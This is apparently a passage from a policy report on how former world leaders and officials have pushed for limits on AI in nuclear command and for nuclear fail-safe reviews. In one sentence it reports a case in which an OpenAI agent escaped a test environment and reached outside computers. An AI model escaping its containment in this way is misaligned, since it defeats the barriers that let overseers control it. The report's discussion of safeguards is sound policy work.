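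Governments could also reduce the danger without limiting software. Since 1998 India has sponsored a yearly resolution that calls on states to take nuclear weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets. If a missile took several hours to prepare, a ten-minute false alarm could not lead to its launch, whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. Inspectors could check some of the necessary steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles, more easily than they could check computer code. Chambers and colleagues would object that the option to launch on warning helps deter an attack on missile silos.

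## Former presidents and prime ministers as advocates

Some former presidents and prime ministers ask governments to limit AI in nuclear command. Their best-known group is the Elders, which Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. Its chair is Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Other members include former presidents of Ireland, Liberia, Mexico and Mongolia, and former prime ministers of New Zealand and Norway.

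In April 2025 the Elders explained clearly why a promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough, but they have been less clear about what governments should do instead. Santos also signed the Rome Declaration of July 2026, in which Nobel laureates and others called for a treaty on AI in nuclear command. But its sentence about launch decisions would require less of the United States than the country had already promised.

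### What a former leader can offer

Jimmy Carter, a founding member of The Elders who died in 2024, was responsible for American nuclear weapons as president from 1977 to 1981. His complaint about the black book of strike plans came from that experience, but after leaving office he could only recommend changes.

None of the 12 members listed in The Elders' *Nuclear Weapons Policy Position Paper* (2025) has led a nuclear-armed country, and they know more about diplomacy than about commanding nuclear weapons. Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico served on an international commission on nuclear disarmament, and Elbegdorj Tsakhia, as president of Mongolia, sought international recognition of his country's nuclear-weapon-free status. This experience would help them negotiate an agreement, but not judge how much a leader can take in with seven minutes to decide.

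Former leaders can often get meetings that campaigners cannot. The Elders describe their method as "private diplomacy and public advocacy", and their delegations visited North Korea in 2011 and Iran in 2014. A minister who changed a policy after a private conversation might never say so. The public record could therefore understate the Elders' influence, and outsiders cannot check claims that private talks worked.

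Their names attract reporters too. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reported on an appeal by more than 130 public figures and named Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, first. Campaigners know this, and the title of the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) puts former heads of state first, although only nine of the more than 200 prominent signatories had been heads of state or ministers.

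A former leader usually has no vote on a defence bill and no current intelligence about the systems in question. Santos complained in 2026 that governments do not sufficiently understand how AI is affecting nuclear command, but he is no better placed than an academic witness to explain it. Former leaders also do not have to answer for the results of their advice, for example if they recommend taking missiles off alert and an enemy then attacks. They can therefore say things a minister would avoid, but ministers can easily ignore them for the same reason.

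### How the Elders arrived at nuclear command

The Elders issued a statement on AI in 2023, soon after heads of AI companies signed a warning that compared the technology's risks with pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders warned that uncontrolled AI could make disasters more likely, including an accidental nuclear launch. They wanted a country to ask the UN's legal experts to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency, but made no proposal about launch systems.

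The Elders made their next big appeal with the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Elders and Future of Life Institute release open letter* (2024), published on 15 February, asks for "long-view leadership" on threats to humanity. In one sentence, the letter urges governments to restart arms control talks and build global governance for AI, but it does not connect the two or mention nuclear command.

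Brown signed the letter, as did Julia Gillard of Australia and Oscar Arias of Costa Rica. Brown was the only former leader on the Elders' published list who had held the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the letter did not discuss how a leader makes that decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* listed 2,672 signatures by September 2026, a small number for a worldwide appeal.

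The Elders discuss the subject most fully in their April 2025 position paper, which describes a hypothetical system in which AI supplies all the data for a launch decision. They argue that this would leave meaningful human control "seriously undermined", even if a person still had to press the button. Lin's automated chain has the same weakness.

The Elders also suggest backing up any use of AI with other means of checking what is happening, similar to dual phenomenology, the American rule for checking missile warnings. Applied strictly, their rule would prevent an AI assessment from being the only evidence a president sees. None of the nuclear clauses that senators proposed in 2026 would do that.

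The Elders also propose steps that have little to do with software. They estimate that a Russian or American president has four to eight minutes to decide, close to the seven in Blair's timeline, and expect AI to speed up military events further. They think the best way to protect that time is to take weapons off high alert and remove warheads from service. A mistake by a machine would then be less urgent, because nobody could launch immediately. Defenders of high alert reply that two countries might race to get their weapons ready again in a crisis, and each might see the other's preparations as the start of an attack. The Elders accept that states will probably want to keep some weapons usable at short notice, so their proposal would reduce this danger without removing it.

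The paper gives legislators a good argument but is less useful on what the law should say, and it contains no clause they could put in a bill. The Elders want governments to define and expand the "emerging norm" that people must make any "major decision" related to nuclear use, but they do not say which decisions are major. They also ask the nuclear states for high-level dialogue and call for more research into both the risks and the benefits of AI.

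The Elders made a similar request when they visited Hiroshima shortly before the bombing's 80th anniversary in August 2025. Their *No More Hiroshimas* asked nuclear states to discuss "guardrails" on AI in weapons systems, with a focus on meaningful human control. It did not repeat the argument about where a leader's information comes from.

### Four Elders in the Moses Room

The Elders took their case to the British Parliament in 2025. BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, organised a meeting in the Moses Room of the House of Lords with the Elders and the European Leadership Network, a group of people with a wide range of views on European security. BASIC's *Elders Warn the House of Lords the World is Sleepwalking* describes what each speaker said.

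Santos opened with the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, which then stood at 89 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. He complained that the risk of nuclear war used to bring demonstrators onto the streets all over the world, while now "it seems nobody cares". The Elders' own position paper gives a slightly more hopeful picture, in which public concern has grown in some countries but has put little pressure on governments.

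Zedillo presented the Elders' main nuclear proposals. They want every nuclear state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. About 2,000 weapons are now on high alert, and the Elders want states to take as many as possible off alert and keep far fewer ready for use. They also want the United States, Russia and China to cut their arsenals to no more than 500 warheads each. Zedillo argued that these states could mothball weapons and still have a credible deterrent. BASIC does not report him linking any of this to AI, although the position paper treats lower alert levels as the best way to protect leaders from decisions made at machine speed.

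Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, spoke about accidents and said that Britain, though perhaps a minor nuclear power, could still be a voice for disarmament. She asked how it was going to use that voice. That same year, Britain used its vote in a UN committee to oppose the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded human control.

In BASIC's account, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was the only speaker who raised AI in nuclear command. She warned that it "threatens to undermine human control of nuclear weapons" and called for serious dialogue between nuclear states. The account is a summary, so other speakers may have mentioned it too. If the summary is complete, peers heard the Elders' conclusion about AI but not their best reason for it, which is that a person can press the button and still have no independent way of knowing what is happening.

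Jana Baldus of the European Leadership Network warned that expectations for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were low, and it ended without an agreement. In the discussion, Lord Browne, who had sat on the Lords committee on AI in weapons, urged other nuclear states to follow the US Congress's example on fail-safe reviews of their own systems.

Three outside groups, not the House of Lords, organised the Elders' event. They held it in a room that peers also use for formal business, including debates in which ministers have to reply. No minister had to attend the event or answer anything said there, and BASIC lists no ministers among the speakers. Such events have no official transcript and cannot produce recommendations that the government must answer.

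James Johnson was much less famous than any of the Elders, but he gave his evidence in June 2023 in a formal proceeding, before a committee appointed by the House of Lords. Parliament published an official transcript, peers drew on the evidence in their report, and the Ministry of Defence then had to respond in writing. Its response avoided the question of a prohibition, so a formal proceeding does not guarantee a useful answer, but anyone can read the response and see what the ministry left out.

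Members can use what they learn at informal events in formal proceedings. For example, a peer could have followed up Robinson's warning the next day with a written question asking whether the prime minister would always receive an assessment of a missile attack that did not depend on AI. Ministers could answer without describing the equipment, though recent replies suggest they might refuse.

### From the March 2026 declaration to Rome

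On 27 March 2026 the Elders published a declaration on AI, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The signatories were five Elders, all former presidents or prime ministers, and 11 others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They complained that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons too soon. The timing was good because Senator Slotkin had introduced her bill ten days earlier, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

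But The Elders and their co-signatories included only one sentence on nuclear risk in the declaration, warning that the biological, chemical and nuclear dangers "could be catastrophic", and did not mention nuclear command. Nuclear command is also missing from the priorities in The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, an outline of their work on AI. Their priorities there for military uses are mainly international law and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Elders run separate programmes on AI and nuclear weapons, and a subject that belongs to both can easily get less attention than it deserves.

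At an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome in July 2026, Santos warned in *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity* that as leaders rely more on AI for information about nuclear decisions, the risk of losing meaningful human control grows. He added that no existing nuclear agreement takes account of AI. That is fair if "agreement" means a treaty, since the promises about AI that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 and the General Assembly's majority made in 2025 are not binding. The last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had also expired earlier that year, as Kimball reminded the same audience, so there was no such treaty to which anyone could add a rule about AI.

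| Date | Text | What it contains on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Statement by The Elders | Names accidental launch as a risk, with no proposal about launch systems |
| February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Position paper by The Elders | Independent checks on AI, protection of decision time, and talks among nuclear states |
| 2025 | Hiroshima statement | Talks on AI in weapons systems and meaningful human control |
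| March 2026 | Declaration on governing AI | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 | Speech by Santos | Warns about reliance on AI for information |
| July 2026 | Rome Declaration | No automated final decision, a treaty and fail-safe reviews |

### The laureates' assemblies

The Rome Declaration came out of a series of meetings. Brian Schmidt and David Gross, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, started the meetings after a group of laureates issued a warning about nuclear war in Mainau, Germany, in 2024, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Pugwash is an international network of scientists that works on disarmament. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago in July 2025 and agreed on a declaration.

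A larger assembly met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, from 14 to 16 July 2026. The Vatican hosted it, and the organisers included an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear war, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations among them. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended.

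Santos was one of several former leaders involved. Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister, told participants that rivalry between the United States and China was making international regulation much harder, and that no country could manage these problems alone. Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) also lists Muhammad Yunus, who had led Bangladesh's government as chief adviser, on the programme. The signing took place in the council chamber of Rome's city hall, a political setting that gave the declaration no legal force.

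### What "final" leaves open

The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives the full text, which includes the sentence "An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon." By writing "automated" rather than "AI", the signatories covered a launcher built from simple switches, which most of the 2026 Senate bills might miss. But the word "launch" leaves out nuclear bombs dropped from aircraft, which the Senate Armed Services Committee had covered a month earlier by adding the word "detonation".

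The word "final" limits the sentence most, because a machine could still assess the warning, choose the response and advise the president to fire, as long as he made the last decision. This is Lin's automated chain, and the Elders had warned about the same situation in their position paper.

A more literal reading of the sentence could cause a worse problem by allowing a machine to replace the president. After the president gives an order, the launch crews still have to vote by turning their keys, and a reader could treat those votes as the final decision. The signatories surely did not intend that reading, but a government lawyer would want the text to name the person whose decision counts.

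In one case, the declaration's wording works better than the Senate committee's ban on machines making the "decision to initiate" a launch. A president who switched on a dead hand might claim to have made that decision himself, but the machine's judgement would still come last.

The United States had already promised more. Kimball notes that in its report to the 2026 review conference, it committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Both governments could accept the sentence in the Rome Declaration and say, accurately or not, that they already comply.

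### What "reckless" leaves open

The signatories went much further and called for a treaty to preserve meaningful human control by banning the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems used to command and launch nuclear weapons. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, unlike the promises governments have made so far.

"Reckless" implies that some uses of AI are acceptable, such as predicting when a missile part will fail, so this proposal is narrower than the complete prohibition the House of Lords committee recommended. It is also more realistic, since Kimball reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Neither he nor his Russian or Chinese counterpart is likely to describe his own systems as reckless.

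In criminal law, a reckless person generally knows of a risk and takes it without good reason. A treaty that defined recklessness this way would depend on what officials knew when they installed a system, which other governments could rarely find out. It would also not cover accidents caused by flaws that a careful team did not foresee. The engineers behind the Soviet warning system had not foreseen the sunlight that caused the false alarm of 1983, and a careful team building a warning model could also miss a dangerous flaw.

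The treaty's purpose, meaningful human control, might provide a better test. It would forbid any use of AI that left a leader without the information, time or authority to decide otherwise. But the declaration does not define meaningful human control. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) records that participants repeatedly discussed how hard it is to define when AI also affects whether information can be trusted.

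It may be unfair to expect 200 people to draft a treaty in three days. Negotiators often start with a vague aim and later replace it with specific rules, some of which were proposed at the assembly. In addition to firebreaks between warning software and launch authority, Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems. Governments might refuse to describe those tools, but a treaty could at least require them to report which steps a person must carry out.

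### Reviews, alert levels and the Chicago text

The declaration also calls on nuclear states to hold fail-safe reviews to make their forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". Taken literally, that phrase refers to hostile or runaway AI. It does not clearly cover approved software that works as designed but reports an attack that is not happening, so a state could pass such a review and still give its leader a false warning.

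Some of the most useful requests appear later, under nuclear disarmament. The signatories want states to lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launch on warning and prevent cyber attacks on nuclear command. Each would reduce the harm from a bad warning, whether a person or a machine produced it. Christopher King suggested something similar about cyber attacks to the Lords in 2023.

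The Chicago declaration of 2025 covers AI more briefly but is more precise in places. Its signatories asked for longer decision times, so that leaders could establish whether their information was reliable, and for a two-person rule, under which at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear force (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, 2025). The Rome signatories kept the request for more time but not the two-person rule.

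The effect of that rule depends on what "involved" means. If it only requires advisers to take part, it would change nothing in the United States, where advisers are already on the call but cannot overrule the president. Requiring a second person's consent would end the president's sole authority and protect against one leader's poor judgement, but that person would have to be found within minutes. It would do less to protect against faulty software, because two people who read the same false assessment may both believe it.

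The Rome text covers much besides nuclear command, including job losses, AI systems that improve themselves and a coordinated slowdown in AI development. This breadth reflects who took part. The text is so broad that a minister can praise the declaration without mentioning the few lines about a launch decision.

### Hotlines before a treaty

Eleven days after the signing, Nikita Gryazin argued in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that governments should begin by improving the crisis tools they already have. He does not oppose a treaty but expects negotiations to take years. Meanwhile, states could test their hotlines, set up new ones where none exist, and agree on how to contact each other about an incident involving AI. They could also give notice of military exercises that involve autonomous systems, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for preparations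 to attack.

Gryazin's model is the Vienna Document, which requires governments in Europe and beyond to exchange military information, announce major exercises and consult when tension rises. An AI version could start with voluntary statements of how each state keeps people in control. He thinks a later treaty could build on these habits.

There is a strong case for starting with these measures because most do not require anyone to inspect software. A government can tell whether the other side answered the hotline. The measures would also help with false alarms that have nothing to do with AI. But they depend on governments using them in good faith, and Russia's participation in the Vienna Document did not prevent its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

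Hotlines would help least in the final minutes. In Blair's timeline, the president would have to fit a call to Moscow into his remaining seven minutes and believe the government he suspected of attacking. Lin thinks a nuclear war would most likely grow out of conventional fighting, and a hotline would be more useful during that fighting, days or hours earlier. Gryazin also wants weapons taken off high alert, which would give leaders more time for the call.

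He is more specific than the Rome signatories about human control. He argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the time and authority to disregard it. A country could adopt the first rule on its own, without revealing how its software works. The rule would address the danger that a president might not know an assessment came from AI, which the bills in Congress mostly overlook.

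Gryazin would also widen the fail-safe reviews to check whether corrupted data could get through and whether people can still interrupt an automated process, and he would have states repeat them as the technology changes. He mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside computers. He takes this to show that assurances about a model's behaviour are no substitute for barriers around it, not that such a system could break into nuclear command.

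### Other former leaders, in Asia and beyond

The InterAction Council, another group of former heads of state and government, met in Beijing in October 2024 under Bertie Ahern of Ireland and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria. Its *Beijing Statement* (2024) urged states to adopt no-first-use policies and take weapons off hair-trigger alert. Under a separate heading, on prosperity, it called for global governance of AI. The statement also called for using AI to predict risks and prevent conflicts, but did not discuss AI in nuclear command.

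This looks like a missed opportunity. Five weeks later Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders were evidently willing to address the subject. The meeting in Beijing also illustrates a weakness of relying on access. A Chinese friendship association hosted it, the former leaders praised China's foreign policy, and the first nuclear promise they asked for was one China had already made.

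Former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon of South Korea, former Mongolian president Elbegdorj and Pakistani lawyer Hina Jilani signed the Elders' Hiroshima statement. They encouraged Japan to engage with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but did not ask it to do anything specific about AI. Japan has no nuclear weapons, though it could raise the issue with its ally, the United States.

An earlier meeting, held by the International Group of Eminent Persons in Yokohama in May 2024, is sometimes grouped with the efforts of former leaders because of the group's name. Its 15 participants were experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons, including the United States, Russia and China. The Japan Times' *Yokohama nuclear arms reduction meet ends* (2024) reports that they called for dialogue on how AI and other new technologies affect disarmament.

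Former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta joined Santos and Robinson in signing the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses of AI that nobody should allow. Examples included using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). Governments have moved more slowly. The Manchester Compact on AI safety that Andy Burnham wants G20 members to sign would come almost a year after the deadline, and it is unclear whether it will cover nuclear weapons.

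All these texts are collective, so many people with different views have to accept them. A former leader who had held launch authority could add to them by writing alone about how much he was told, how long he expected to have to decide and what he would have wanted to check. Brown could do this within the limits of secrecy, but Santos and Robinson cannot, because they never had to prepare for a decision to launch.

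### Whether legislators took up their proposals

Legislators and former leaders have asked for several of the same things, but legislators were often the first to make the main proposals in the Rome Declaration. The House of Lords committee called for an international prohibition in December 2023, two and a half years before the laureates asked for a treaty. In the defence law for fiscal year 2022, Congress required a safety review of American nuclear systems. On 10 June 2026, five weeks before the signing in Rome, the Senate committee approved its ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons.

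Legislators may have had some influence on former leaders. Santos was on the panel at the Lords event where Browne argued for fail-safe reviews, and the following year he signed a declaration calling for them. But other participants could equally have added the idea to the declaration, since experts had promoted such reviews for years.

Similar statements that came later are weak evidence of the Elders' influence. Mexico led the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025, but that does not show that Zedillo, a former Mexican president, had any part in it. The parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control in December 2026, five months after the Rome assembly, but most governments had already voted for the same principle at the UN.

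Legislators who want to use the former leaders' work would do better to start with the Elders' position paper than with the Rome Declaration. The paper's demand for an independent check on AI could become an amendment requiring officers to confirm any warning against data that the software has not processed. Legislators could then cite the support of several former presidents, but they would still have to persuade voting colleagues and officials who know what the software does.

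## Former ministers and officials, and the campaign for fail-safe reviews

The United States had completed two fail-safe reviews of its nuclear forces before the Rome Declaration called for such reviews in 2026. Sam Nunn supported the first in the early 1990s, when he was a Democratic senator from Georgia and chairman of the Armed Services Committee. From 2020 he campaigned for the second as co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group he helped to found. Congress ordered that review in the defence law for fiscal year 2022, so the campaign is a good case for studying whether former officials can change nuclear policy.

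### What reviewers look for

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it does no harm when part of it breaks. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, finds one of the first nuclear uses of the term in a US Air Force memorandum of March 1958. Bombers on alert could take off and fly towards their targets, but they would turn back unless they received a specific order to continue, so a radio failure would not lead to an attack. Missiles cannot turn back, so today's safeguards have to work before launch.

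The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of safeguards: coded devices that staff must activate before a weapon can be fired, switches that prevent detonation even if other protections fail, and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon. A fail-safe review checks whether such measures still work and whether new threats can bypass them.

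The 2022 law required the US defence secretary to charter a federal advisory committee, a panel that advises the government from outside, to carry out the fail-safe review. Berghofer describes the reviewers as semi-independent, because they had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise. NTI wanted them to consult scientists and private companies as well as officials.

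According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the Pentagon said the review would cover nuclear weapons, their command and control, and the systems that warn of and assess attacks. This scope is wider than that of most launch bans in Congress. The reviewers had to consider mistaken use as well as unauthorised use, so they could examine a case in which a president lawfully orders a launch because a computer has wrongly reported an attack.

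Reviewers also have to protect the president's ability to launch. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop an authorised crew if the code doesn't arrive. Section 1644 of the 2022 law describes the earlier committee's task as testing for both "assurance against unauthorised use" and "timely, reliable execution when authorised", as Berghofer quotes it. A committee that considered only accidents might recommend safeguards that the military would reject.

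Congress hears the results in classified briefings. The public may learn very little for decades, which makes it hard to judge the quality of a review.

### The two American reviews

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led the first review from 1990 to 1992. Berghofer reports that Congress mandated the review. NTI says Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed Kirkpatrick, with Nunn's strong support, and does not mention a mandate. Both accounts could be true, but NTI's gives the administration more of the initiative.

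Berghofer finds evidence that the review committee's advisory recommendations led the Navy to add coded control devices to the Trident missiles on American submarines, the most secure part of the nuclear force. The Navy made the change in the late 1990s, after several years.

Congress ordered the next fail-safe review through section 1644, and in October 2022 the Biden administration announced in its Nuclear Posture Review that the Pentagon would commission it. NTI says the fail-safe review was finished in 2024. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has published the findings.

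It is less clear who has heard them. In October 2025 Berghofer assumed that the Pentagon had not yet briefed Congress, because the Trump administration had said nothing about the review. NTI, on a page that lists events from 2026, says Congress received a briefing. The briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote, or it may have happened earlier without her knowing. NTI is better placed to know, but it has an interest in showing that its campaign produced results. A member of either armed services committee could settle the question by asking for the date of the briefing, without revealing what the reviewers found.

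### Where AI and cyber attack come in

The campaign's main new argument at first was the risk of cyber attack. Moniz and Nunn (2021) asked for a review in *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*. They warned of cyber threats and of nuclear systems that would rely more on "digital and automated technologies", but did not mention AI. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, was NTI's other co-chair.

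AI had become more prominent in the campaign by February 2026. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), Nunn, Moniz, Lord Browne and others warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. NTI now calls for a new generation of "AI-informed" reviews. This suggests that it considers the review completed in 2024 insufficient, although nobody outside government can say how much that review dealt with AI.

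A fail-safe review would have to be repeated. US Strategic Command now relies on AI, and a committee that finished in 2024 cannot have tested software installed since then. A single update could also change how an approved warning program behaves.

Reviewers examining a program that combines satellite and radar data could feed it the 1979 training tape, or data like that produced by sunlit clouds in 1983, and follow the false report through the command system to see who would stop it. They could have another team tamper with the training data. Then they could switch the program off during an exercise to see whether officers could assess an attack without it.

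The 1958 idea of failing safely is hard to apply to such a program. A bomber that turns back when its radio fails is harmless. A warning program that reports "no attack" whenever it fails would prevent a mistaken launch, but it could also hide a real attack. Reporting "attack" instead would be more dangerous. The best it could do is report that it has failed and leave officers with the original sensor data. That works only if the program detects the failure, which neither the Soviet nor the American warning system did.

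The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had raised this problem in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended that the United States prioritise research on fail-safe protocols for AI and on uses with low technical risk, and publish the work where possible. It also thought a ban on fully autonomous systems was warranted until people understood the technology better.

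War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a stricter standard, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and judge each command system against it, rather than relying on a promise to keep a human in the loop. The standard is attractive because it directly limits the risk of an accidental launch.

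Such a small risk is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a warning program raises fewer than one false alarm in a million assessments, engineers would need about three million assessments in a row without one. At one a minute, that would take nearly six years, during which nobody could change the software. Even then, the result would hold only if future conditions resembled those in the test.

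Engineers could estimate how often each safeguard fails and multiply the figures. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer misses one error in 100, both would fail once in 100,000 cases. But that calculation assumes the failures are independent, and automation bias would link them, which could make joint failures much more common. A review could expose these shared weaknesses even if no committee could calculate a reliable probability of nuclear war.

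### Browne's question in the Lords

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, has pursued the idea in Britain. He is vice-chair of NTI and chairs the board of the European Leadership Network. As a peer he can question ministers in Parliament, and on 6 March 2023 he asked whether the government planned a review like the American one.

When another peer, apparently the former defence secretary Lord Reid, raised AI, Baroness Goldie, answering for the Ministry of Defence, promised human political control. The ministry repeated that promise to the Lords committee 11 months later. Goldie added that "very robust procedures" would stop an unauthorised intervention or an intervention by another state.

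That assurance concerns interference with the weapons and does not address the risk that a prime minister acts on a false report. A fail-safe review should examine that risk too. Britain's reliance on submarines makes such a mistake less likely, and the government could have said so without revealing secrets.

Lord Kamall, a Conservative, then asked how Britain would learn from the American review. Goldie replied that Britain shares information and intelligence and is "always willing to look at what other nations do". She did not promise to ask the United States for the findings or to hold a British review. Browne returned to the subject in 2025, when he appealed to other nuclear states at the Elders' meeting.

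Berghofer writes that Parliament has not discussed the subject since Browne's question. This is true if the subject is strictly fail-safe reviews, but Lord West's written question about AI in nuclear command covered some of the same risks.

Britain may already do much of what Browne wants. Berghofer describes a secretive body in the Ministry of Defence, the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group, that apparently audits the nuclear deterrent for vulnerabilities and tries to anticipate new ones. In 1992, a separate group published a report on the safety of British nuclear weapons. Berghofer wants the ministry to tell Parliament more about such bodies, especially as Britain gives its aircraft a nuclear role again.

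France shows that a government can disclose more. Its Defence Code assigns responsibilities under the *contrôle gouvernemental*, the rules for government control of the nuclear deterrent. The code separates the people who carry out nuclear operations from those responsible for security, and a special branch of the gendarmerie protects the weapons. Officials report to Parliament on how the system works, and in 2024 the government updated the rules to address new threats to information systems. French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they consider their system specific to France.

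The French code gives members of parliament something definite to ask about, although publishing the rules does not prove that they work or replace testing by outsiders. A British MP who wants to know whether anyone independent has tested the warning software has no equivalent document to start from.

### What four former officials achieved in 2007

Nunn had earlier co-written a much more famous piece of advocacy, "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", with George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, and William Perry, a former defence secretary. *The Wall Street Journal* published it on 4 January 2007. Two of the four had served Republican presidents and two were Democrats, and none was a natural supporter of disarmament campaigns.

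They combined the distant goal of a world without nuclear weapons with practical steps towards it. One step was to change the posture of deployed weapons to give leaders more warning time and reduce the danger of accidental or unauthorised use. The case for fail-safe reviews rests on the same concern.

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. The following month he met the four men at the White House and praised them for helping to galvanise opinion. The UN Security Council endorsed the goal that September, and in 2010 the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

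The article came first, and Obama publicly praised the work of the four men who wrote it. It is harder to show that he would have acted differently without them. He had worked on securing weapons and dangerous materials as a senator, and he needed a new treaty anyway because the existing one was due to expire in December 2009. The four men probably made his goal easier to defend, since opponents could not easily call Kissinger or Shultz naive.

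Their more specific requests had less success. They wanted the United States to ratify the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate has never approved it. New START expired in 2026. The United States still keeps the option to launch on warning. A president today has no more time to decide whether to launch than in 2007, even though four of the best-known figures in American security policy had asked for more.

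### Legislators, writers and advisers

A former minister who sits in a legislature can get an answer. Browne got the government's position on the record with only a few sentences, and another peer could follow up immediately. He was also asking for something his own organisations promote. That is not improper, but it means his question is not independent evidence of concern in Parliament about the campaign's subject.

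Writers reach far more people, but nobody has to reply to them. Moniz and Nunn argued in *The Washington Post* for an American review, and later in *Foreign Affairs* for other countries to follow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on “Confronting the New Nuclear Peril”* summarises the second article. Former Australian minister Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, warned about AI in nuclear weapons systems in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries. Because her organisation wants the weapons abolished, safer command systems could only be a partial answer for her.

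William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, was a member of the House of Lords when he wrote about AI in *The Times* in 2023, so he could put any question from his column to a minister himself. Parke, like Nunn after leaving the Senate, had to persuade a serving legislator to do it.

In October 2023, at the end of his life, Kissinger returned to the subject in a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. The essay drew on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for talks between the United States and China on AI. A month later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold such talks, and their statement on human control followed in November 2024. The timing alone does not show that the essay made a difference, because officials were already preparing the 2023 summit when it appeared and many other people wanted AI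 on the agenda.

Advisers have the best access to the weapons systems. Kirkpatrick's committee could examine details that no journalist or ordinary member of Congress would see, and the Navy's coded devices suggest that officials took its work seriously. In return, advisers give up the ability to argue in public about what they found. If the Pentagon rejects a recommendation, they need a legislator with the right clearance to keep asking about the flaw.

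Nunn had an advantage because he had held all these positions at different times. He knew how a defence bill passes and could cite an earlier review as a precedent. Few of the former presidents and prime ministers who signed the Rome Declaration could do the same in Washington.

### Taking the campaign abroad

NTI has worked with groups in Europe and Asia since 2020 to promote reviews elsewhere. It has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, and took the idea to Beijing in 2025. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* set out a plan to campaign in Britain, France, Russia and NATO from the spring of 2024.

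The campaigners' best argument is that a country can review its own systems without waiting for anyone else. Nobody has to negotiate or verify a treaty, so the objection that inspectors cannot see software does not apply. A Russian review would make the United States safer even if Moscow never published it, because the review might find a fault that would otherwise cause a mistaken launch. But if reviews can stay secret, a government could also announce one and not carry it out.

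Berghofer reports that "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states write a glossary. Officials are unlikely to agree to a fail-safe review if they cannot agree on what the term means. Some countries without nuclear weapons worry instead that nuclear-armed governments will offer safer arsenals as a substitute for smaller ones.

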